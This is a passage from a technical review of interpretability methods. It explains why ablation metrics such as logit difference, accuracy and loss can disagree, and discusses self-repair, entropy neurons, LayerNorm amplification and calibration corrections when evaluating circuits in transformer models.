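The growth in an answer's lead across a layer is also not the same as the effect of removing that layer, because later layers respond to what earlier ones add. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including OLMo and Mistral, the vectors from neighbouring layers tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exact opposites). When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, before the late growth in Mistral's margin, and it concerns whole vectors rather than one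 token's lead, but it is still a reason to confirm any apparent amplifier by ablation.

### Xu's ablations in three small models

The most direct evidence that a large loss of margin can leave accuracy almost unchanged comes from Xu's study, which includes the OLMoE experiment described at the start. Xu tested three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, released in 2023, and OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, both from 2024. Each model did four tasks:

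- IOI, with 500 prompts.
- *Greater-than*, with 500 prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 is correct.
- *Successor*, with 118 sequences of days, months, ordinals or numbers to continue.
- *Variable binding*, with 500 prompts that state where two people live and then ask about one of them.

For each task, Xu chose a group of heads by their attention patterns, such as the five that attend most strongly from the end of a greater-than prompt to the starting year. Xu then mean-ablated the group and measured top-1 task accuracy over the whole vocabulary. As a control, Xu ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, with ten draws for the main comparisons. The table lists ablations for which Xu gives both metrics.

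| Model and task | Heads ablated | Change in logit difference | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, IOI | 5 S-Inhibition heads | −3.00 | +0.6 |
| OLMo, greater-than | 5 heads attending to the starting year | −1.98 | −0.6 |
| OLMoE, greater-than | 5 heads attending to the starting year | −2.33 | −4.6 |
| OLMoE, greater-than | 8 heads attending to the previous token | −2.21 | −6.0 |
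| Pythia, IOI | Name Movers and S-Inhibition heads | −4.47 | −52.8 |
| Pythia, variable binding | 5 heads attending to the right city | +1.04 | +37.4 |

The two metrics clearly disagree in the first two rows. An accuracy change of 0.6 points is three prompts out of 500, while the logit difference fell by three-quarters in OLMoE and about two-fifths in OLMo. The two groups of heads in OLMoE's greater-than task even rank in opposite orders under the two metrics, though the gaps are small. Xu found a large drop in the logit difference with almost no change in accuracy in only two of the twelve task-model combinations. In Pythia, ablating the corresponding greater-than heads lowered accuracy by 68.6 points.

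For greater-than, the logit difference is the average logit of all the numbers above the starting year minus the average for those below it. Both averages can change a lot without changing which number has the highest logit. Many answers are also correct, so the top answer could change from 45 to 60 and still count as right. OLMo's stable accuracy therefore doesn't show that its answers stayed the same.

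The OLMoE result is harder to interpret because the model's accuracy was only 58.6% before any ablation. It ranked the right name above the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, but on about 41% of prompts a function word or punctuation mark outranked both names. Ablating five Name Movers lowered accuracy by 18 points, whereas ablating the S-Inhibition heads did not lower it. Xu concludes that the Name Movers determine which token ranks first and the S-Inhibition heads determine how far it outscores the other name.

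Top-1 accuracy in OLMoE therefore mostly measures whether the right name scores higher than tokens such as "the", while the logit difference measures whether it scores higher than the other name. The Name Movers could affect the first comparison and the S-Inhibition heads the second, without either group being a pure amplifier. A better test would be the share of prompts on which the right name still scored higher than the wrong one. With the average lead down to 0.95, the wrong name may have moved ahead on some prompts, including ones where accuracy could not fall because "the" already ranked first.

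The positions of the heads offer some support for amplification. In GPT-2 small, the S-Inhibition heads come before the Name Movers and steer them. In OLMoE, three of the five S-Inhibition heads are in layer 13, after all five Name Movers (layers 9 to 12). Those three cannot work by steering the Name Movers that Xu identified, so they may instead widen a gap that already exists. Measuring the two names' logits after each layer could confirm this.

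In Xu's controls, removing five random heads from the same layers as OLMoE's S-Inhibition heads lowered accuracy by 10.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 13.5. The S-Inhibition result is within one standard deviation of that average, so it isn't clearly different from the effect of removing random heads. The ten-draw controls measured only accuracy, so they don't show how much of the 3-logit drop would also occur with random heads. The comparison is much clearer for the Name Movers, where removing random heads lowered accuracy by 0.5 points on average with a standard deviation of 5.1, and for OLMo on greater-than, where it had no effect on accuracy.

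Xu tested one checkpoint of each model, so another training run might divide the work differently. One of Xu's results also conflicts with earlier research, for unexplained reasons. Xu reports that GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one on only 57% of IOI prompts, while Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%, and Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, report more than 99%. The agreement between the two earlier studies suggests that Xu's prompts or scoring did not suit GPT-2. One possible reason is that Xu chose words that are single tokens for the three main models but didn't check them against GPT-2's tokenizer. The discrepancy casts some doubt on the IOI baselines but doesn't affect the greater-than result, which uses different prompts.

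### When other components make up the loss

Accuracy can also stay the same after a researcher removes a component because other components compensate, an effect known as self-repair. Comparing the component's direct and total effects helps distinguish self-repair from amplification. The *direct effect* is what the component's own output adds to the logits, with every other component's output held fixed. The *total effect* is how much the logits change when the component is ablated and the outputs of later components can change in response.

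Suppose "Mary" leads by 5 and a head directly contributes 2 of that. If nothing compensates, removing the head leaves a lead of 3, so amplification is enough to explain why the answer stays the same. Now suppose "Mary" leads by 2 and the head contributes 3. Removing it should put "John" ahead by 1. If "Mary" still leads, accuracy is unchanged, as in the first case, but self-repair must have made up part of the loss.

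McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared direct and total effects in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They resampled the output of one layer at a time and tracked the logit of the model's original top answer. For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer reduced this logit by less than the layer's direct effect, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers.

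Two responses accounted for the difference. In some cases a later attention layer increased its contribution, and some late MLP layers that normally lower the leading token's logit lowered it less after the ablation. Together, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where they were strongest. The MLP layers' normal effect also shows that not all late layers amplify the leading token. The model had no dropout during training, so dropout cannot be the general explanation for backup behaviour, although Wang and colleagues had suspected it was the cause in GPT-2 small.

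Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in single heads and ordinary text. They defined it as

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. This compensation is called self-repair. Researchers measured it for every head in Pythia-1B over a million tokens, and for heads in several other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

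The normalisation step before the unembedding causes some of this repair without any backup component. It divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head whose output aligns with the rest of the stream shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains grows. Rushing and Nanda found that this restored around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat this figure as a rough indication.

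Apart from a fixed offset in some models, normalisation multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it can restore part of the margin lost when a head is removed but cannot change the order of the tokens. If removing the head puts "John" ahead, a smaller divisor only increases that token's lead. This part of self-repair can therefore reduce the measured effect on the logit difference, but it cannot explain why the model's top answer stayed the same.

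Researchers disagree about whether the remaining repair comes from components that switch on when others fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many apparent backups are counterweights, which already oppose the removed signal in the intact model. In each of four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the model's ability to judge statements as true or false. Instead of deleting this signal, they varied its strength, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and measured the contribution of later components at each step. A backup that switches on should stay flat and then jump. A counterweight should follow a straight line:

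contribution = *own* + *γ* × *λ*

Here *own* is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and *γ* is negative for a counterweight. With *own* at 1 and *γ* at −2, a component lowers the lead by 1 in the intact model and raises it by 1 when the signal is gone. In an ordinary ablation, this 2-logit change would look like compensation, although the component follows the same rule in both cases.

Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. The straight lines also predicted the results at signal strengths that Ahmad and colleagues had left out of the fit. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in those components, but weaker evidence about self-repair in general, because the 81 components were chosen for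 promoting or suppressing words related to truth, and the linear rule held only within the signal's normal range.

A circuit has to include a counterweight to reproduce the model's logit difference, because the counterweight influences the intact model's output. Leaving out a truly dormant backup would not affect an ordinary sufficiency test, since the backup has no influence until another component fails.

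### Removing components together

Researchers usually test for redundancy by ablating several components at once and comparing the damage with the sum of their separate effects. In the earlier example of four heads, the answer reversed only when all four were removed, yet no head had compensated for another. A joint effect on accuracy that exceeds the sum of the separate effects is therefore not enough to show self-repair. When heads act independently, their joint effect on the logit difference is about equal to the sum of their separate effects, so a clear excess on that metric is much stronger evidence.

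*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small using the logit margin between the two names. Ablating the three Name Movers changed the margin by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Ablating them together with the eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

They also developed a way to find such backups. They ablate each remaining head twice, once with the Name Movers present and once with them removed, and rank the heads by how much removing the Name Movers increases the effect. This ranking placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups, which suggests that the backups respond specifically to the loss of the Name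 Movers.

Gong and colleagues also removed the Name Movers while preventing the heads their method had selected from changing their outputs. The margin then fell sharply, so those heads were responsible for much of the repair. The Name Movers were either present or absent in these comparisons, so the results don't show whether the selected heads switch on suddenly or respond in proportion to the missing signal.

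Xu's joint ablation in Pythia is more ambiguous. Removing the Name Movers alone raised IOI accuracy by 7 points, and removing the S-Inhibition heads alone lowered it by 33. Removing both lowered it by 53 points, from 90.4% to 37.6%, and reduced the average logit difference from +4.00 to −0.47. Xu takes this as evidence of a redundant pathway. The result does show that heads that seem unhelpful by themselves can matter once others are removed. But Xu reports the separate effects only in accuracy, so we can't check whether the combined fall of 4.47 logits exceeds the sum of the separate changes in logit difference. Some of the extra loss of accuracy could come from the two ablations together eliminating the correct answer's lead in logits.

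The same problem affects a result in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026). Ye trained ten small transformers, each with four layers of four heads, to sort lists of three to seven numbers, and tested them on longer lists. A list counted as correct only if every number was in the right place. Ye then ablated components that had large training gradients but little apparent importance. Ablating them one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating them together lowered it by 43.8.

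Ye describes the joint effect as 14 times greater than the individual results predict and concludes that the components compensate for one another. But the factor of 14 is the joint loss divided by the average loss per component, not by the sum. Ye's counts imply three or four such heads per model, whose separate losses would add up to roughly 11 points, so the joint loss is about four times the sum. An all-or-nothing score could produce this still large excess without any compensation.

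The amount of redundancy also varied widely across the ten models. In one, single ablations lowered accuracy by 9 points on average, and the joint ablation lowered it by only 14. In another, single ablations had almost no effect, but the joint ablation eliminated all 73 points of the model's accuracy. The models differed only in their random seed for training, so the amount of redundancy in one model doesn't reliably predict the amount in another, even with the same architecture and task.

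Measuring performance at several depths can show when a model recovers. Balef and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in their table-prediction models and used separately trained output stages to measure performance after every later layer. A drop followed by a recovery indicates self-repair, whereas no drop at any depth suggests that the skipped layer was redundant from the start. The models usually could not recover from losing the first layer, but they often recovered from losing a middle or late one. Balef and colleagues contrast this with language models, where removing the last layer usually causes a noticeable loss, probably because that layer sharpens predictions formed by earlier ones. Their experiments cover only tabular models, but the method could test that explanation in language models.

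### Shifting the odds without flipping the answer

Interventions that try to change the answer, rather than remove a component, lead to the same disagreement between metrics. Makelov and colleagues wanted to find where GPT-2 small represents the order of the two names in an IOI prompt. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in whether "Mary" or "John" came first, and copied part of the model's internal state from one to the other. A successful patch should make the model choose the wrong name. They measured success in two ways:

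logit-difference decrease = 1 − (logit difference after the patch ÷ original logit difference)

interchange accuracy = the share of patches after which the model predicts the wrong name

A decrease of 0% means the patch had no effect, 100% means the two names are tied, and anything higher means the wrong name is ahead. Some patches replaced a whole component, while others replaced only its value along one direction.

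| What the patch replaced | Logit-difference decrease | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All of MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in MLP layer 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream, found by optimisation | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream, found from the Name Movers' attention | 111.5% | 45.1% |

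The single direction in the MLP layer removed nearly half of the logit difference but changed only about one answer in 24. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference because three components with an effect of this size would be enough to reverse most answers. If their effects added up, they would reduce the logit difference by 140%, about as much as the most effective direction in the table, which changed three-quarters of the answers.

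An average decrease above 100% doesn't guarantee that most answers change. The last patch in the table had an average decrease of 111.5% but changed fewer than half of the answers. Makelov and colleagues calculate the percentage for each prompt before averaging, so a prompt on which the two names were nearly tied can have a very large value and pull the average up.

The 46.7% decrease in logit difference correctly measured the patch's effect, but most of that effect came from the intervention rather than from the way GPT-2 small does the task. Replacing the whole MLP layer, including the patched direction, did not reduce the logit difference at all. Makelov and colleagues explain that the direction is the sum of a part that varies with the order of the names but has no effect on the output, and a part that can affect the output but normally hardly varies. Patching along this direction uses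 the variation in the first part to activate the second, creating a pathway the model doesn't ordinarily use. When they removed the part with no effect on the output and patched along what remained, the decrease fell from 46.7% to 13.5%.

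## Components that set the model's confidence

Amplifying layers widen one answer's lead. Other components raise or lower the model's confidence in whatever it predicts by scaling all the logits together. Ablating one of these components can change the loss, the KL divergence and the logit difference without changing the ranking of the tokens. Confidence here means the output probabilities, not the confidence a model states in words, which *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) traced to a separate circuit.

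### Temperature and calibration

The simplest change of confidence is a temperature T, a positive number that divides every logit before the softmax:

probability of token t = exp(logit(t) ÷ T) ÷ the sum of exp(logit ÷ T) over all tokens

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and one below 1 sharpens it, but neither changes the ranking of the tokens. Circuit A, which halved all the model's logits, gives the same output as the full model at a temperature of 2. The table shows how this changes the loss when the model's top answer, "Mary", is right and when it is wrong.

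| | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logits (Mary, John, the) | 5, 2, 1 | 2.5, 1, 0.5 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Probability of "John" | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Loss if "Mary" is correct | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Loss if "John" is correct | 3.07 | 1.81 |

Lower confidence raises the loss by 0.24 when the model is right and lowers it by 1.26 when the model is wrong. On prompts with these logits, a temperature of 2 therefore lowers the average loss if the model is wrong more than about 16% of the time.

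Suppose the model is wrong on 30% of the examples. Its average loss is 0.97, and circuit A's is 0.76. Measured against an ablated model with equal logits, circuit A recovers 258% of the loss gap, only because it is less confident than the model. That lower confidence still increases its KL divergence from the model, so the two loss-based metrics can disagree with each other as well as with accuracy.

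A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is correct. For example, it should be correct on about 94% of the prompts where it gives its answer a probability of 0.94. Cross-entropy loss rewards calibration, so training can favor components that adjust the model's confidence and do little else.

### Entropy neurons

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how one such group of components operates. Earlier researchers had noticed neurons in GPT-2's last MLP layer with unusually large output weights that barely favoured any token over another. They called these entropy neurons, after the measure of how spread out the output probabilities are. Training usually penalises large weights, so these neurons had to be useful.

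Entropy neurons work through the final LayerNorm, the normalisation step before the unembedding. In GPT-2 small, the unembedding converts 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, and about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional space have almost no effect on any logit. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into those directions. Their output still makes the residual stream vector longer, which increases its standard deviation. LayerNorm divides the vector by that standard deviation, so everything else in the stream shrinks, and so do all the logits.

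For example, if a neuron adds a vector as long as the rest of the stream and at right angles to it, the stream becomes √2 (about 1.41) times as long and the logits shrink by the same factor. To produce a temperature of 2, the added vector would have to be √3 times as long as the rest, so a neuron that works this way needs large weights.

Stolfo and colleagues tested the explanation by mean-ablating single neurons over 25,600 tokens of web text and measuring the absolute change in loss. They then repeated the ablation while holding the LayerNorm divisor at its original value. This made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons, and in some cases nearly all of it. The share of the effect that depended on the divisor was about 80% in GPT-2 small (2019), LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2 (both 2023), but only 30–40% in Pythia (2023)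 and Gemma 2B (2024). In Pythia and Gemma, most of these neurons' effect on the loss therefore doesn't come from changing the temperature through LayerNorm.

Absolute changes in loss matter because an entropy neuron raises the loss on some tokens and lowers it on others. These effects partly cancel in the ordinary averages that loss recovered uses, so a neuron can look unimportant by that metric while changing the probabilities on nearly every prompt.

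One of the most powerful entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, neuron 2378 in the last layer, acts as a hedge against confident mistakes. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its average, the loss fell slightly on tokens the model predicted correctly but rose sharply on some that it confidently got wrong. In one passage, the model wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron limited the resulting loss.

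The neuron is most active when text repeats itself, which makes the next token look easy to predict. On passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy, restricting the neuron cut the entropy of the output by up to 70%. On natural text with repeated six-token phrases, the reduction was at most 20%, so the 70% figure is an extreme case.

Attention heads partly control this neuron. GPT-2 small has induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it. Stolfo and colleagues forced three of them to attend only to the first token of the text, as such heads tend to do when they have nothing to copy. The neuron's activation on repeated text then fell close to its level on unrepeated text. An induction head can therefore affect the loss in two opposing ways, by raising the logit of the token it copies and by activating a neuron that lowers the model's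 confidence.

Whether a circuit includes entropy neurons depends on what its components are. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running, so their IOI circuit keeps GPT-2 small's entropy neurons, though it doesn't list them as components. In a circuit made of individual neurons, any entropy neurons left out are ablated. Mean ablation removes only part of their function, because each neuron still contributes its average output. The circuit keeps a typical level of confidence but can't adjust it from prompt to prompt.

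### Later evidence on entropy neurons

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested the same mechanism in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* by removing LayerNorm's division. They replaced each divisor in GPT-2 with a fixed number, one at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement so it could adapt. Mean-ablating any of the top three entropy neurons raised the loss in the original GPT-2 medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened these neurons, but only removing LayerNorm disabled them completely.

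The altered model was overconfident. The average entropy of its output fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from about 0.02 to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues doubt that the loss of the entropy neurons fully explains this, since the attention and MLP layers also received inputs that varied more in size.

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave several language models contexts that contradicted facts the models had learned in training. They found that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context, and that ablating them significantly changes what the models generate. If ablation changes the top token, the neurons must do more than set a temperature, as the low LayerNorm shares in Pythia and Gemma already suggest. A researcher should therefore check answer agreement after ablating an entropy neuron, even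 though the name suggests that only confidence will change.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions that had received further training, which is known to alter confidence. The two had largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar output weights, so the study concludes that these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. The similarity is limited evidence for this conclusion because output weights show only what a neuron does when it is active, and further training could still change how active it is.

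### Token-frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also discovered neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how often the token occurs in text. They began from the observation that Pythia 410M's output moves closer to these overall token frequencies when the model is less certain. For a neuron with strength c,

new logit of token t = old logit of t + c × log(frequency of t)

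A positive c favours common tokens and a negative c favours rare ones. A negative c can still bring the output closer to the overall token frequencies. One neuron in Pythia 410M does this by suppressing common tokens, which the model otherwise predicts more often than they occur.

Stolfo and colleagues measured how much of a neuron's effect runs through token frequency by ablating the neuron and then restoring the part of the logits that follows the frequency pattern. In GPT-2 small and Pythia 1B, they found neurons for which the restoration removed about 60% of the ablation's effect on the loss. In Pythia 1B, these neurons moved the output toward or away from the token frequencies about as much as entropy neurons did, but in GPT-2 small, entropy neurons moved it much more.

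A token-frequency neuron, unlike a temperature, can change the ranking of tokens. If "the" is 100 times as common as "Mary", their log frequencies differ by 4.6, and a neuron with a strength of 0.5 raises the logit of "the" by 2.3 relative to "Mary". This changes the model's answer if "Mary" was ahead of "the" by 1, but not if it was ahead by 4. In both cases, the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" stays the same if the two names are equally common.

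Token-frequency neurons therefore matter most when accuracy is measured over the whole vocabulary and function words score close to the correct answer. OLMoE's IOI results fit this case because function words or punctuation often outranked both names. Nobody has shown that token-frequency neurons cause this, but ablating one in OLMoE could change IOI accuracy considerably without affecting the logit difference.

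### How ablation changes confidence

A circuit can have the wrong confidence even if the researcher has not removed any component that controls confidence. Ablating a single head often shrinks the residual stream slightly, and LayerNorm then amplifies what remains, which is one source of self-repair. A sufficiency test removes almost everything, so the amplification can be much larger.

Suppose 20 components each push the residual stream 10 units towards "Mary" over "John", for a total of 200. The final LayerNorm divides this by 50, giving a logit difference of 4. A circuit that keeps only five of these components has a total of 50, so its logit difference would be 1 with the original divisor. But if ablation has reduced the divisor to 12.5, the logit difference is 4 again, and the circuit appears to account for the whole behaviour with a quarter of the components. Accuracy would not detect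 the problem, and in this case neither would the logit difference or the loss.

The final LayerNorm's divisor matters even for single heads. Baroni and colleagues measured each head's contribution to the correct token's logit in GPT-2 small in two ways. One kept the divisor fixed, and the other subtracted the head's output and let the divisor adjust. The results differed by 49% of the average effect, so attributions that treat LayerNorm as a constant can poorly predict the effect of removing a head.

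Rescaling by the final LayerNorm doesn't change how the model ranks the output tokens, but rescaling by an earlier LayerNorm can change the model's answer. If an earlier LayerNorm amplifies the input to an attention head, the head may attend to different tokens. Amplifying the input to an MLP layer may activate different neurons.

### Limiting the amplification

Zhang (2026) had to deal with this amplification in *Sparse but Not Simpler* when comparing circuits in vision transformers, which classify images by treating image patches as tokens. Zhang tested whether pruning, which permanently deletes most of a model's weights, makes the model's circuits smaller. Each circuit had to reproduce the model's decisions about whether an image belonged to one class, with all nodes outside the circuit mean-ablated.

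Zhang limited the amplification with a LayerNorm clamp. For each image, the full model runs first and supplies its own standard deviation at every LayerNorm. The circuit then uses

divisor = the larger of the full model's standard deviation and the circuit's own

The circuit divides the stream by the full model's divisor or its own, whichever is larger, so a stream that ablation has shrunk is not amplified. Zhang first used the full model's divisor in every case, but an ablated stream is sometimes much larger than the original, because average values can add variation that the original image did not produce. Dividing such a stream by the smaller original divisor made numbers overflow, and nine circuits collapsed to zero nodes during the search.

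Zhang scored how well each circuit matched its model with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Zhang retrained the pruned models either on labelled images or by having them imitate the unpruned model. The table gives the average kappa for circuits of 100 image classes.

| Model | Kappa with the clamp | Kappa without it |
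|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 70% of weights removed, trained by imitation | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| 70% of weights removed, trained on labels | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 90% of weights removed, trained by imitation | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 90% of weights removed, trained on labels | 0.74 | 0.70 |

Chance agreement is near one half, so the fall in kappa from 0.78 to 0.63 means the circuit disagreed with the unpruned model on roughly 18% of images instead of 11%. Kappa depends only on decisions, so most of the drop must come from LayerNorms inside the network rather than the last one.

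Zhang searched for these circuits with the clamp on, so they had adapted to it, and some loss without it is to be expected. Circuits found without the clamp also depend on the treatment used in their search. Those that Zhang trained on labels, with LayerNorm free to rescale, lost accuracy when their divisors were fixed at the full model's values. The drop was 22.6 percentage points in the unpruned model, 19.2 at 70% pruning and 11.3 at 90%.

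The clamp can affect a study's conclusion. On 20 classes with the clamp, the pruned models trained by imitation had larger circuits than the unpruned model, by 0.77 percentage points of all nodes at 70% pruning and 0.29 points at 90%. Without the clamp, their circuits were smaller than the unpruned model's, by 0.18 and 2.32 points. Only the 0.77-point difference is clearly distinguishable from zero, so the experiment shows that the comparison is sensitive to the clamp but doesn't establish that the clamp reverses it.

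The clamp also makes the circuit's loss harder to interpret, because the full model's divisor depends on every component, including the ones the researcher has ablated. Entropy neurons work mainly by changing that divisor, so a clamped language-model circuit could receive much of their effect without containing them. A clamped circuit is useful for finding which components determine the answer, but its loss is weak evidence that it contains the components that control the model's confidence.

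### Fitting a scale and shift to the logits

Another approach is to leave LayerNorm alone and correct the circuit's output. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code with most of their weights fixed at zero, then pruned them to find small circuits for 20 simple tasks. After they chose which nodes to keep, the circuits were often badly calibrated, so they fitted a scale and a shift to the final logits before judging whether a circuit reached its target loss. They write that it's "unclear whether this is principled to do in general."

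A positive scale is equivalent to a temperature of T = 1/scale, so it cannot change the circuit's answer. The shift can change the answer because it adds different amounts to different tokens, which moves the threshold between them. For example, suppose a circuit has to close a string with a single or double quotation mark, and its logit difference in favour of the single mark is 3 when the single mark is right and 1 when the double mark is right. The table shows what each correction would do.

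| | Single mark is right | Double mark is right | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit's logit difference | 3 | 1 | 50% | 0.68 |
| After a shift of −2 | 1 | −1 | 100% | 0.31 |
| After also multiplying by 3 | 3 | −3 | 100% | 0.05 |

The circuit had information that separated the two kinds of prompt, but it always gave the same answer. The shift produced the correct decisions, and the scale brought the loss below Gao and colleagues' usual target of 0.15. A study that uses both a shift and a scale should report accuracy before and after the shift, because the shift may have supplied part of the decision.

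The argument for correcting the scale is that ablation changes it for reasons unrelated to the task. The correction is a single number with no information about individual prompts, so it can't supply the circuit with the right answer. Without it, a search might add nodes only to restore the size of the residual stream, making the circuit look more complicated than the computation it is supposed to explain.

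One argument against rescaling the logits is that the full model may use real components to set their scale. Gao and colleagues give the example of a circuit that counts nested brackets to decide how many to close. Ablating its final MLP layer raised the loss, but they could remove the layer if they strengthened the signal that fed it. This is equivalent, they note, to the scale and shift they apply to the logits, so the scale had replaced a working part of the model.

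Gao and colleagues checked that the part was simple. On ordinary code, removing the final MLP layer's use of this signal raised the model's loss by 0.00027 nats per token, while replacing it with a linear function raised the loss by only 0.00006. In the same circuit, an attention layer appeared to amplify a signal from the layer before it. Removing its output to the relevant channel raised the loss by 0.004 nats per token, while replacing that output with a linear function of the earlier signal raised it by 0.0007. In both cases, the linear function avoided about four-fifths of the increase in loss, which supports treating these parts mostly as amplifiers. They warn that rescaling used more freely can "hide" superposition, in which a model spreads several features across the same nodes.

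Whether the correction is legitimate therefore depends on the claim. A fitted scale is harmless if the claim is that a circuit determines which answer the model gives, because scaling leaves every answer unchanged. But if the circuit is supposed to explain the model's loss or probabilities, the explanation relies on a scale it doesn't explain. The loss before and after the correction, together with the fitted value, shows how large the unexplained part is.

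### A test for missing confidence control

The same correction, without the shift, can show why a circuit has a higher loss than the model. The researcher takes prompts that the search did not use and divides them into two sets. On the first set, they find the one temperature that minimises the circuit's loss. On the second, they apply that temperature and measure how much of the loss gap closes:

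share closed = (circuit's loss − circuit's loss at the fitted temperature) ÷ (circuit's loss − full model's loss)

Finding the temperature is easy because the loss has only one minimum as 1/T varies. The full model also needs its own fitted temperature. Otherwise a circuit can appear to close the gap by being better calibrated than the model. Fitting the circuit's temperature to minimise KL divergence from the model avoids this problem and needs no labels.

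For circuit A, the best temperature is 0.5, which restores the logits to 5, 2 and 1 and reduces the KL divergence from 0.14 to zero. Circuit C wrongly ranks "the" first. Its best temperature is about 18, which makes all three tokens nearly equally likely and reduces the KL divergence from 1.96 to 0.82. More than half the gap closes even though confidence was not the main fault, because spreading probability more evenly lowers the divergence when the top-ranked token is wrong. A partial improvement is therefore weak evidence that a circuit lacks the components that set confidence, especially if the fitted temperature is extreme or answer agreement is low.

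If a single temperature closes nearly the whole gap, the circuit ranks and spaces the tokens much as the model does, but its confidence is off by a roughly constant factor. The cause could be a missing component or LayerNorm's response to the ablation. Returning the entropy neurons to the circuit, with LayerNorm free to rescale, helps tell these causes apart. If the fitted temperature moves close to 1, the circuit was probably missing those neurons. If it hardly moves, the more likely cause is amplification from the ablation or a missing amplifying layer.

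If the gap remains, the circuit may still lack a component that adjusts confidence differently on different prompts, as neuron 2378 does. Fitting a separate temperature to each prompt tests for this, provided the fit uses KL divergence from the model over the whole vocabulary. A fit to the correct answers would sharpen every right prediction and flatten every wrong one. A fit to only two candidate tokens could match the model exactly on any prompt where the circuit and the model prefer the same token. If the KL divergence is still large with separate temperatures, the circuit gets the relative positions of the tokens' logits wrong, which adjusting its confidence can't fix.

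## Components that work against the correct answer, and the model's errors

Some components lower the logit of the correct answer. Removing one of these negative components from a circuit improves its score on metrics of task performance but worsens its score on metrics of resemblance to the model. The same conflict affects whole circuits, many of which reproduce nearly all of a model's correct answers but few of its mistakes.

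### How each metric treats a negative component

The best-studied negative components are the two Negative Name Movers in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues removed both from their IOI circuit, the circuit's logit difference between the correct and incorrect names rose to 4.07, which is 114% of the full model's 3.56.

Suppose a negative head always lowers the logit of "Mary", the correct answer, by 2. The table compares the full model with a circuit that lacks only this head. The full model answers one prompt correctly, but the head causes it to answer the other incorrectly.

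| | Right prompt, model | Right prompt, head removed | Wrong prompt, model | Wrong prompt, head removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits (Mary, John, the) | 5, 2, 1 | 7, 2, 1 | 1.8, 2, 0 | 3.8, 2, 0 |
| Top answer | Mary | Mary | John | Mary |
| Logit difference | 3 | 5 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| KL divergence from the model | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.46 |

Removing the head raises task accuracy from 50% to 100%. The removal only raises the correct answer's logit, so it can turn a wrong answer into a right one but never the reverse. Keeping the head therefore never helps in a search for the most accurate circuit. Answer agreement falls from 100% to 50%, because the circuit no longer makes the model's mistake.

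The loss-based metrics disagree with each other. On average over both prompts, the circuit recovers 160% of the loss gap and 243% of the logit difference, measured against an ablated model with equal logits. The removal worsens the KL divergence score on both prompts, including the one where the answer stays the same.

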